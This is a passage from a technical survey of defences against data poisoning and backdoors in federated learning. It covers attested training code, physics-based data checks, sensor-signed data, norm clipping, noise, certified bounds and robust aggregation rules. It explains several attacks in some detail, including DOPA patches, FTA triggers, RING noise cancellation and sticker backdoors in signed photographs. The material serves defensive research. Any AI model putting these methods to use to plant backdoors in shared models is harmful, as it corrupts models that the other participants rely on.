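Guo and colleagues tested VerifiableFL with four clients over ten rounds. Six language and image models trained 5% to 11% slower than on unprotected machines. Part of the slowdown came from the protected virtual machines, which slowed training by 1% to 7% even without the records. Checking blocks against the Merkle tree cut the speed of reading from disk by 62%, but reading is a small part of training.

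These figures come from an emulation, because no processor on the market supports exclaves. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a program in a protected virtual machine uses a secret key to communicate with the processor's security chip. An attacker who steals this key can request signed reports with any content. The full design replaces the key with a page of memory that only the virtual machine and the security chip can use. That requires changing AMD's firmware, which Guo and colleagues could not do.

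Guo and colleagues used a virtual TPM instead, which is software that imitates a security chip. It runs inside the same virtual machine at a higher privilege level and signs the records. Its speed should be close to the full design's, since a signature from AMD's real security chip took less than three milliseconds longer. They call its guarantees "slightly weaker" than the full design's, presumably because its signing key is in memory that an attacker might read. Neither version is meant to withstand an attacker who physically extracts keys from the security chip.

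### Attested cleaning

A cleaning program can remove suspicious examples before training, and VerifiableFL can show that a client ran it. The cleaning task signs a record that lists a commitment to the cleaned dataset as its output. The auditor then checks, without seeing the data, that the training task read a dataset with the same commitment. If the client skipped the cleaning or put the deleted examples back, the two commitments differ.

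Guo and colleagues demonstrated this with a small classifier that finds and removes toxic or abusive text. Running it took 257 seconds per client and added 2% to GPT-2's training time. They measured only the time, not how much poisoned data such a filter would remove.

Whether cleaning removes the poisoned examples probably depends on the attack. Ye and colleagues' malicious clients trained on harmful requests with helpful answers, and a classifier for harmful text might recognise many of them. It would probably not remove a polite refusal, or a trivia question that begins with "Firstly", one of the triggers that Zhao and colleagues used. The attacker also needs a copy of the cleaning program to run it, so it can test its poisoned examples in private and commit only to those that pass.

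An attested program can also enforce the simpler limits described earlier, such as a valid range for pixel values or a maximum number of examples. Checking these limits doesn't require judging what an example means.

### Checks based on physical laws

Range checks test each number separately, but readings from a physical process must also be consistent with one another. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this consistency to check data from water treatment plants. In its main experiment, ten simulated plants trained a shared detector that learns what normal sensor readings look like and raises an alarm at anything else. Three malicious plants added recordings of cyberattacks to their data so that the detector would learn to treat those attacks as normal.

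One kind of rule says that water must flow when a pump is running and must stop when the pump is off. The other concerns the level of a tank:

$$\Big|\,\Delta L - \Big(\sum_j a_j F_j + c\Big)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in level over five seconds, $F_j$ are the flow meter readings, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. A program fits the constants $a_j$ and $c$ to clean records. If a net two litres per second flow into a tank with a base of two square metres, the level should rise by 5 mm in five seconds. A row that shows a 1 mm fall is off by 6 mm, so it breaks the rule if $\varepsilon$ is less than 6 mm. The check rejects a batch if more than 1% of its rows break a rule.

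Across three water systems, the check rejected none of the 25 honest datasets. In two of the systems, it rejected every batch in which the attacker had shifted, shuffled or rescaled some sensors' readings without adjusting the others. It missed some of these batches in the third system, which had too few flow meters for any tank rules. In the main experiment, plain averaging, the median and norm clipping accepted every update trained on poisoned data. The data check accepted every client that trained on honest data and then tampered with its update, the attack that attested code should prevent.

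Nijsse and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rules and changes the poisoned readings just enough to satisfy them. The table compares two sets of rules on the main dataset. Damage means how much worse the detector becomes at recognising the attacks the malicious plants wanted to hide.

| | 5 rules | 9 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that break the rules, of 35 | 12 | 20 |
| Poisoned batches accepted before adjustment, of 60 | 24 | 3 |
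| Poisoned batches accepted after adjustment, of 60 | 51 | 38 |
| Damage removed by the adjustment alone (%) | 48 | 55 |
| Damage removed by adjustment and check together (%) | 58 | 78 |

Having to satisfy the rules reduced the attacker's damage by about half, because the adjusted readings resembled the real attack less closely. With nine rules, the check also excluded some batches that the attacker could not adjust to comply, but its extra contribution was not statistically significant with five. One adjusted batch had a flow meter reading of −62 cubic metres per hour, so adding a range check might have excluded more.

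The 78% figure needs some caution. The detector was poor at recognising the targeted attacks even without poisoning. Under plain averaging, it flagged about 20% of the readings from these attacks when only honest clients trained it. It flagged 13% after poisoning and 19% with the nine-rule check. Nijsse and colleagues also added the extra rules after the first five had missed a ten-hour attack in the same recording, which may make the nine rules look better than they would on new attacks. All ten clients' data came from one plant, and plants with different equipment would need different rules.

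The approach is of little use where data follow no known equations. Nijsse and colleagues found no useful rules for a boiler and steam turbine, so the check accepted everything. Typed text and holiday photographs follow even fewer rules. Genuine readings in the wrong order can also pass, because they break the rules only where one recording joins another.

To keep the readings private, Nijsse and colleagues designed a cryptographic version of the check. The client commits to 1,024 rows with a Merkle tree, the server picks 32 at random, and the client proves that at most one of them breaks a rule. The proof takes 12 seconds to produce and reveals none of the readings. However, nothing connects the committed rows with the update, so a client can pass the check with valid rows and then train on others.

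Attestation could close this gap. An approved program could read the rows, check them, train on the same copy in memory, and sign the commitment to those rows together with the hash of the update. Nijsse and colleagues did not build or test this combination.

### Data signed by sensors

A sensor with its own signing key can show that readings came from a real device and that nobody changed them afterwards. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for medical devices that are too weak to train a model. The devices pass their readings to a hospital computer that the other participants do not trust.

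A certificate authority first inspects each type of device and signs the device's public key. The hospital registers the device by publishing a commitment to this key, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the authority signed it. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, in this case the key and the certificate. In each round, the device signs a hash of a batch of readings, and the hospital's computer proves three things together:

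- the signature on the batch is valid,
- the key that made it belongs to a registered device,
- the new model parameters result from training on that batch, starting from the current shared model.

The third part links the update to the data, which the water plants' proof does not do. It is also the slowest part. For a tiny network with nine inputs and six output classes, a round took 45 seconds with 10 examples and 159 seconds with 40, of which checking the signatures took only about 6 to 10 seconds. If attested hardware did the training, the program could check the signatures itself, and the operator would not need the slow proof of training.

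The tests used one worker and software that stood in for both the sensor and the certificate authority, so they measured computational overhead, not the security of real devices. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a dishonest authority could certify devices that do not exist. They suggest that devices sign a counter with each batch so that a hospital cannot resubmit an old result. If the server required consecutive counters, the hospital could not omit batches unnoticed either.

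One of the system's stated aims is to exclude data poisoning by clients, but signatures protect only against changes made to readings after the device takes them. A dishonest client can still put a blood-pressure cuff on the wrong patient or warm a thermometer by hand. A scanner can also sign an image but cannot determine whether it shows a tumour, so a hospital that supplies the diagnosis can label a genuine scan of a tumour "healthy". Preventing this would require a doctor whom the other hospitals trust to sign the diagnosis.

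### A certified camera and a staged scene

Apple (2026) introduced a certified camera that shows the same limit. Its Reference Image mode for the iPhone is meant to help people prove that a photograph is real. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), the camera sensor creates its own signing key during manufacturing and signs each frame as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(R \,\|\, h)$$

where $R$ is the raw pixels and $h$ a hash of other data, including the time. The phone's Secure Enclave adds a second signature, and Apple's servers check both before they produce the viewable picture. Using the mode for federated learning would need some changes, since sending every photograph to Apple's servers defeats the purpose of keeping training data on the phone.

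Suppose a federation trains an image classifier only on photographs with valid sensor signatures, and each phone's attested program checks the signatures locally. An attacker wants the model to classify green cars with a small yellow sticker as birds. The attacker puts the sticker on some green cars, photographs them with a certified phone and labels the pictures "bird".

The sensor signs an accurate record of the light it received. The dataset commitment stays the same in every round, the pixel values are in range, and a filter for offensive material finds none. The approved code then trains correctly on the pictures and produces an update that teaches the model the backdoor. Every signature is genuine and every signed statement is true, but none of the statements covers the label or the reason for the sticker.

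Trusted labels would stop this version of the attack. The attacker could respond by attaching the sticker to a large screen and photographing the screen while it shows pictures of birds. An independent person would correctly label these photographs "bird", but the model might still learn to associate the sticker with birds. The backdoor would probably be weaker, because the model can already predict the label from the bird in each picture.

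Developers raised the obvious trick of photographing a screen as soon as Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) quotes Apple's promise that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". That promise holds even for a photograph of a screen, because the sensor did capture the screen.

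Signed photographs would make some attacks harder. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker adjusted individual pixels to imitate a chosen gradient. If the attacker had to photograph the altered image on a screen, the screen, lens and sensor noise would disturb those adjustments. Attacks that use visible objects or wrong labels don't need that precision. For example, Wang and colleagues' attacker could have photographed real Southwest planes and labelled them as trucks. Taking the photographs also takes time, but a phone on a stand in front of a slideshow could produce thousands of signed pictures overnight.

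## Norm clipping

A poisoned update reaches the server as a vector, whether the attacker computed it from bad data or forged an attestation and invented the numbers. Norm clipping limits the length of that vector, also called its norm. The server sets a threshold $C$ and replaces each update $u$ with

$$u' = \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u \rVert / C)}$$

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than $C$ to length $C$, keeping its direction, and leaves all other updates unchanged. With $C = 1$, the update $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $(0.3, 0.4)$ does not change.

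### How far malicious clients can move the average

Suppose that the server gives all $n$ clients equal weight, and let $B$ be the set of $f$ malicious ones. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so the malicious clients' part of the average satisfies

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in B} u'_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in B} \lVert u'_i \rVert \;\le\; \frac{fC}{n}$$

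With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and $C = 1$, those ten can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. Without clipping, a single update of length 100 would move it by 1.

The bound holds for any update an attacker can send, but only if the server weights clients equally. If the server weights them by their number of examples, the bound becomes $C$ times the malicious clients' share of the total weight, and they can raise that share by duplicating their data.

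The limit also applies to each round separately. If the ten clients take part in 50 rounds and always push the model in the same direction, they can move it by a total of $50 \times 0.1 = 5$, unless honest updates pull it back. One dishonest hospital among ten has the same influence, and it could realistically take part in 50 rounds. Honest clients counteract an untargeted attack much more than a backdoor whose trigger is missing from their data.

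Clipping does not restrict an update's direction. Wang and colleagues proved that a backdoored version of a network can be close to the original, so a small total change to the weights may be enough to insert a backdoor.

### The first tests against backdoors

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether clipping, which privacy researchers already applied to updates before adding noise, could also stop backdoors. The model learned to classify digits handwritten by 3,383 people, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of those same 7s.

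The attacker knew the threshold. It trained a backdoored model, keeping the parameters close to the current ones, and then multiplied the update by about 30 so that its length was at most $C$. One malicious client took part in every round and could move the average by up to $C/30$ each time.

A threshold of 3, which allowed a movement of 0.1 per round, stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 5, which allowed 0.17, did not stop it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so a threshold of 3 hardly affected them. The attack also became much weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

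An attested attacker could not carry out this attack, because the agreed training code would not keep the parameters near the current model or multiply the update. The attacker would have to send whatever update ordinary training produced. If its length was below 2, like that of most honest updates, a clipping threshold of 3 would leave it unchanged. The update would then move the average by less than 0.07, so the attacker would need more rounds or a backdoor that required a smaller change to the model. Sun and colleagues described clipping only as a possible defence against the attacks known at the time. A year later, Wang and colleagues got a backdoor past clipping with mislabelled rare images and normal training.

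### Choosing the threshold

If the clipping threshold $C$ is far above the length of honest updates, an attacker can make its own update much longer than theirs. For example, if honest updates have length 0.3 and $C = 3$, a forged update can count for as much as ten honest ones.

A threshold far below the length of honest updates slows learning. If honest updates have length 2 and $C = 0.1$, each one shrinks to a twentieth of its size, and the model may need many more rounds. The server could multiply the average by 20 to compensate, but this would also multiply the malicious part by 20. Once every update is longer than $C$, lowering the threshold further shrinks honest and malicious updates by the same factor, so their relative influence does not change.

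A low threshold also affects some honest clients more than others. A hospital with unusual patients tends to produce updates with large norms, so clipping may halve its contribution while leaving a typical hospital's unchanged.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of a low limit in a related system. Each client clipped the gradient of every training example to a maximum length $C$ and added random noise in proportion to $C$. The malicious clients could not alter the clipping or the noise, so they resembled attested attackers. Six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious, and they added a white square to half of their images of handwritten digits. The table shows the results under plain averaging.

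| Limit $C$ per example | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 96.6 |
| 20 | 92.1 | 97.8 |

Lowering the limit from 20 to 1 reduced accuracy by 30 points, but the backdoor still worked most of the time. With a fifth of the clients malicious, no limit in this test gave both a useful model and protection from the backdoor.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

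The right threshold depends on the model, the data and the stage of training. In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that honest updates had a length of about 1.2 in round 10 on a dataset of handwritten characters and 0.3 on a dataset of clothing pictures. The lengths also fluctuated early in training, which made it hard to choose a fixed threshold. So they discarded the largest and smallest lengths in each round and used the average of the rest as the threshold.

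The server can also set the threshold to the median length of the updates, or to another quantile such as the 90th percentile. The threshold then adjusts as honest clients' updates grow or shrink, but malicious clients can influence it because the calculation includes their updates.

Suppose seven honest hospitals send updates of length 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0. The clipping threshold, set at the median length, is 1.0. If three malicious hospitals join and send very long updates, the median of all ten lengths is halfway between 1.5 and 2.5, so the threshold doubles to 2.0. This also doubles the malicious hospitals' limit per round, from 0.3 to 0.6. If they send very short updates instead, the threshold falls to 0.7, and clipping shortens five of the seven honest updates instead of three.

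More generally, let $\alpha = f/n$ be the malicious share and $q$ the quantile that the server uses, so that $q = 0.5$ for the median. Malicious clients that send the longest updates move the threshold to roughly the honest clients' quantile

$$\frac{q}{1-\alpha}$$

and malicious clients that send the shortest move it to $(q - \alpha)/(1 - \alpha)$. With 10% malicious clients, they can move the median to about the 56th or 44th percentile of the honest lengths. That matters little if honest updates have similar lengths, but it can matter a lot if the clients' data differ widely.

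High quantiles are riskier. If the server uses the 90th-smallest length out of 100 and 11 clients send enormous updates, the 90th-smallest is one of theirs, so they can set the threshold as high as they like. A plain average is even worse because one client can raise it sharply. If 99 updates have length 1 and one has length 1,000, the average is about 11. Discarding the longest update before averaging would protect against one such client but not two.

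An attested attacker can also move the threshold, though less freely. It can lengthen its update by supplying more examples, or mislabelled ones, and shorten it by supplying examples the model already handles well. The server can limit the damage by using the median as the threshold but capping it at a fixed maximum.

### Clipping on the client or at the server

The agreed training program can clip the update before it signs the hash. The server then doesn't need to see individual updates, which suits systems that hide them for privacy. But this clipping protects the server only if the attestation is genuine. With 100 clients and $C = 1$, nine attested attackers can together move the average by at most 0.09, but one client with a forged attestation can skip the clipping, send an update of length 100 and move the average by 1.

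Clipping at the server does not rely on the client's hardware, so the bound holds even if an attestation is forged. The server must either see each update or, if the updates are hidden, receive a cryptographic proof that each update's norm is within the limit. When the server can see the updates, clipping takes one pass over each update's values. Clipping at the server makes sense even if attested clients have already clipped, because it doesn't change updates already within the limit.

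Only the program on the client can clip the gradient of each training example, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, because the server never sees these gradients. If the client then takes $K$ steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, its update has length at most $\eta K C$ before any noise is added. Clipping each example's gradient also stops an attacker from using an extreme label to magnify a gradient, as in the regression example.

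### Attacks that stay under the threshold

An attacker can also look for a backdoor that takes only a small change to the model. Qiao and colleagues designed one such attack, FTA, in which a small generator network adds a faint trigger to each image. The trigger makes the image resemble ordinary images of the target class inside the classifier, so the classifier can reuse most of what it has already learned. The malicious client retrains the generator for each new version of the shared model.

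In tests of the FTA backdoor attack, the server picked ten clients per round and set its clipping threshold from the average update length after discarding extremes. Each attacked round included one malicious client. Clipping weakened earlier backdoor attacks on three of the four image datasets, but it affected FTA less. On the fourth dataset, honest updates were so long that clipping did little against any of the attacks.

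An attested attacker could not run FTA exactly as published. Malicious clients made five to ten passes through their data, while honest clients made two to five. On one image dataset, the malicious clients also used a learning rate ten times as high. An attested program would fix both settings. The attacker could imitate extra passes by duplicating examples, unless the program limits the number of training steps, but it could not change the learning rate. If the client had to commit to one dataset, the attacker also could not add newly generated triggers to the data each round. Qiao and colleagues did not test the attack under these restrictions.

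*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack closer to what an attested attacker could do. The trigger is a five-by-five-pixel patch in the corner of the image. The attacker makes several copies of the current shared model, trains each on different data with a different learning rate, and adjusts the patch until all of them tend to give the label it wants. The copies stand in for the other clients, whose data the attacker cannot see. The attacker then adds the patch to some of its own images, changes their labels and trains as usual.

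The experiments used 100 clients, ten of them chosen at random each round, and a model already trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so a single malicious client would take part about five times. The table compares DOPA with two older attacks. A3FL, like DOPA, optimises its trigger, while Neurotoxin alters the training so that the update mainly affects parameters that honest clients rarely change. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack ended.

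| Attack | Malicious clients | No clipping | $C = 1.0$ | $C = 0.1$ | $C = 1.0$ plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 23.7 | 97.5 |
| A3FL | 5 | 100 | 100 | 79.4 | 100 |
| DOPA | 1 | 100 | 100 | 90.6 | 100 |

Clipping stopped Neurotoxin almost completely, although that attack normally needs more rounds than it had here. A threshold of 1.0 did nothing against DOPA. With a threshold of 0.1 and equal weights, the malicious client could move the average by at most 0.01 each time it took part, or about 0.05 in total. The backdoor still worked on nine images in ten. DOPA reached a 100% success rate against a form of clipping that suppresses updates far from the coordinate-wise median.

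However, some of this success did not come from poisoning. When Qin and colleagues tested images with a DOPA patch on a model that had never received a malicious update, the model gave 50.4% of them the attacker's label. The patch exploits a weakness already in the model, which limiting updates cannot remove. At the lower threshold, poisoning may therefore account for only about 40 of the 90.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the patch did not work without poisoning, yet DOPA still succeeded 90.5% of the time with clipping, so poisoning probably accounts for most of that success.

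Because the tests started with a model that had already been trained, they do not show how slowly honest clients would learn from scratch with a threshold of 0.1, and so do not establish that such a low threshold is practical. Qin and colleagues also used one fixed random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

An attested attacker could probably carry out DOPA. The paper lets the attacker control its own training, but the attacker only does ordinary training on relabelled images. The attacker can design the patch outside the TEE with its own copy of the shared model. The client made about five passes through its data, so the attack would fit an agreed program that made the same number. A dataset commitment would prevent the attacker from updating the patch during training, but a patch designed before the first round might still work.

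### Adding noise

After clipping, the server can add noise, usually drawn separately for each parameter from a Gaussian distribution. This noise can disturb the precise parameter changes that make a backdoor work.

Adding small amounts of noise has given mixed results. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, clipping at a threshold of 5 failed on its own, but adding noise weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. The paper calls the noise level of 0.025 the variance in one place and the standard deviation in another. The noise would be about six times larger if 0.025 is the variance.

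In Qin and colleagues' tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 had no visible effect on DOPA's success rate. A rough calculation suggests that the noise was too small relative to the malicious updates. Over 50 rounds, independent noise of that size adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.011 in any one direction, while a malicious client that takes part five times with $C = 1$ can push the average by up to 0.5.

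Adding more noise weakens backdoors further but also reduces the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues varied the noise while keeping the limit on each example at 10. With the least noise, the model was 90.3% accurate and the backdoor worked 96.9% of the time. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 79.3% and the backdoor's success rate to 77.3%.

In their system the clients add the noise, which protects their privacy even from the server but gives malicious clients a way to cheat. Li and colleagues designed an attack called RING in which $m$ malicious clients coordinate their noise. Each client $j$ draws a random vector $z_j$ and adds

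$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

to its poisoned update. Each update then looks about as noisy as an honest one, but the $\zeta_j$ sum to zero. When the server adds the updates together, the malicious clients' noise cancels and the full backdoor remains. Across four datasets and six defences that examine updates, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for malicious clients that added noise as agreed.

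An attested attacker could not use RING, because the approved program would draw the noise itself, but clients with forged attestations could. If the server adds the noise instead, these clients cannot cancel it, because the server draws it after they have sent their updates. But clients then have to trust the server with updates that contain no noise.

Noise added by the client also complicates the earlier remedy against rerunning the attested program and picking the best result. If the random seed comes from values the server knows, the server can calculate the noise and subtract it.

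### Certified bounds

With enough noise, clipping can support a mathematical guarantee against every possible attack by a limited number of clients. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a standard way to limit how much a result reveals about any one participant. Training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy at the level of clients if, for any two groups of clients $G$ and $G'$ that differ in one client, and any set $E$ of possible final models,

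$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(G) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(G') \in E] + \delta$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the training process. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that one client makes less difference. Clipping limits how far one client can move the sum of the updates, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to distinguish from chance.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. Take an input, such as an image, and train the model many times with fresh noise. Let $p_A$ be the average confidence in the most likely label and $p_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. The most likely label stays the same for any number of malicious clients below

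$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{p_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{p_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

One of the paper's experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$. If the model is 99% confident in one label and 1% in the other, then $K \approx 3.4$, so three malicious clients cannot change the prediction. Even if the model is completely confident, $K$ is only about 4.5.

Experiments with 200 clients, 20 of them chosen per round, match this. The bound covered about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total, with a 97% accurate model. The task was very easy, however, since the model only had to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. More noise makes $\varepsilon$ smaller, which raises $K$ at first, but too much noise makes the model's predictions less certain and brings $p_A$ and $p_B$ closer together. The bound also covered fewer malicious clients when heterogeneity was greater.

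Xie and colleagues also compared a fixed clipping threshold with one set to the median update length in each round. The fixed threshold gave the best bound on the digits, and the median did better on photographs and tweets. Using the median reveals a little about the clients' updates, which slightly weakens the privacy guarantee and any bound that depends on it.

The server does the clipping and adds the noise, so the bound applies equally to attested attackers and to clients with forged attestations. Xie and colleagues also studied a version in which clients clip each example's gradient and add noise. This version assumes that malicious clients run the agreed program and control only their data, which is what attestation is meant to enforce. The bound then depends on the number of poisoned examples instead of the number of malicious clients.

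With $\varepsilon$ at about 0.4, this version covered about 12 poisoned examples. Clipping whole updates at the server covered about five malicious clients, with roughly 1,250 examples in total. The comparison is approximate because the federations differed in size, but a hospital that relabels a few hundred scans would far exceed a limit of 12 examples.

Calculating the bounds also requires training many models. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 to estimate the average confidences. They point out that the runs can proceed in parallel on several processors, which helps in a simulation. If training one model on real phones takes one to ten days, 1,000 consecutive runs would take about 3 to 27 years. Each run also uses the clients' private data again, so the total privacy loss grows. With fewer runs, the estimates are less certain and the bound covers fewer malicious clients.

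Finally, the bound compares the poisoned model with a clean one on the same input. If a patch already fools the clean model, as DOPA's sometimes did, the bound can hold while both models give the wrong answer. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this by guaranteeing that the prediction stays the same if at most a set number of training examples change and the test input also changes by at most a set distance. The paper demonstrates the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but for a model trained in one place, not for federated learning.

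## Trimmed means and other robust aggregation rules

After norm clipping, the server still averages all the updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates, usually by comparing the updates with one another.

Plain averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same is true of any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. A client that knows the other updates can send one that cancels them and makes the result any vector it chooses.

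### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean treats each of the model's parameters separately. For each one, the server does the following:

1. It collects the $n$ values that the clients' updates contain for that parameter.
2. It sorts them from smallest to largest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$.
3. It drops the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest.
4. It averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}$$

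Suppose five clients send $-50$, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter, and the first client is malicious. Their plain average is $-9.16$. With $k = 1$, the server drops $-50$ and 1.2 and averages the other three values, which gives 1.0. The four honest values average 1.05, so the error is 0.05. If the malicious client sends a million instead, the server drops that and 0.9, and the result is 1.1. Any other value also gives a result between 1.0 and 1.1, so the error is never more than 0.05.

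The protection fails if $k$ is smaller than $f$, the number of malicious clients in the round. If two of the five clients send $-50$ and the others send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, one $-50$ survives the trimming and the result is about $-16$. The server therefore needs an upper limit on $f$ that holds in every round. Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious, the server draws ten clients per round, and it trims two values from each end. About 7% of rounds will include three or more malicious clients. Trimming more values protects these rounds but discards more values from honest clients.

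Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy the trimmed mean costs when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. If each client has $s_i$ examples and the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, and curved everywhere), the distance between the trained model and the best one is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s_i}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

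leaving out logarithms and the number of parameters. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would be there without an attack. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the two terms are equal, so the attack roughly doubles the error. Yin and colleagues also proved that no other rule can improve on this order. The proof for the trimmed mean assumes that extreme gradient values are rare among honest clients.

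In their experiment, they divided MNIST at random among 40 clients. Two clients poisoned their data by changing every label $y$ to $9 - y$ and then trained as agreed, as attested attackers would. Under this attack, plain averaging reached 76.8% accuracy and the trimmed mean reached 86.9%, compared with 88.0% for plain averaging without an attack.

### The median and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, so it trims as much as possible. The server does not need to estimate $f$. In the test by Yin and colleagues, the median reached 87.2%.

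Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which compares whole updates. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the five values above, with $f = 1$.

| Rule | Result | What the server must know | Limit on $f$ |
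|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | An upper limit on $f$ | $f < n/2$ |
| Median | 1.0 | Nothing about $f$ | $f < n/2$ |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | An upper limit on $f$ | $n \ge 2f + 3$ |
| Multi-Krum, averaging four | 1.05 | An upper limit on $f$ | $n > 2f$ |

The limit for Krum is from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). A slightly different version of Krum, in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), works for any $f$ below $n/2$. Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues were the first to prove that Multi-Krum is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

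Krum is riskier than the other rules because it keeps only one update. If it picks a malicious one, the whole step consists of that update. In a test with ten clients in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Krum chose the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The client had multiplied its malicious update by two, which attested code would not do.

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they can produce an update unlike any client's. If three hospitals send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the median is $(0,0,0)$, and the model learns nothing from any of them. The worst-case error of both rules also grows with the size of the model. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the honest gradients vary by a limited amount in every direction, the error can be $\sqrt{d}$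 times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000. In practice, though, the median often does better than Krum.

### Why no rule works when half the clients are malicious

Suppose six clients send updates, three of them 0 and three of them 1. The right answer is 0 if the honest clients sent the 0s, and 1 if they sent the 1s. The server receives the same six numbers either way, so any rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. Replacing 1 with a larger number can make the error as large as the attacker likes.

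The argument applies to every rule that uses only the updates. To get around it, the server needs outside information, such as the clean dataset that FLTrust uses. Attestation helps only indirectly, by making fake clients more expensive.

### The error that heterogeneity leaves

Robust rules still make errors when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, because they treat disagreement as a sign of an attack and honest clients disagree too. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with no attackers. An odd number of clients is split almost evenly between the values 1 and $-1$, with one more client on one side. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return the value held by the larger side.

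They tested this on MNIST with 20 honest clients and a training set in which each digit was rarer than the one before. In a second test, five of 25 clients were malicious and used a mimic attack, in which they all copied one honest client's update. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the columns for different data, the clients held different digits.

| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
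|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| RFA | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

Even without an attack, models trained with Krum, the median or RFA learned only the two or three most common digits. In the mimic attack, malicious clients copied one honest client's updates, which made that client look typical, and the rules then gave less weight to the other honest clients. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original, because they are identical.

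An attested attacker could produce much the same effect using only correct examples. For instance, a company could run five clients and give them all the same dataset, and every attestation would be genuine. Salted dataset commitments would not expose the duplication, because each client's commitment would look different.

Centred clipping held up best. It clips each update's distance from a guess $v$ at the average instead of its distance from zero:

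$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v\rVert}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the maximum distance. Every client keeps some influence, so the rule does not ignore unusual hospitals altogether.

For the other rules, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages vary less than single updates do, but one malicious client corrupts its group's average. If two of 20 clients are malicious, groups of two can raise the malicious share from 10% of the updates to 20% of the averages. Bucketing therefore works best when few clients are malicious.

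#### Measuring a rule's error

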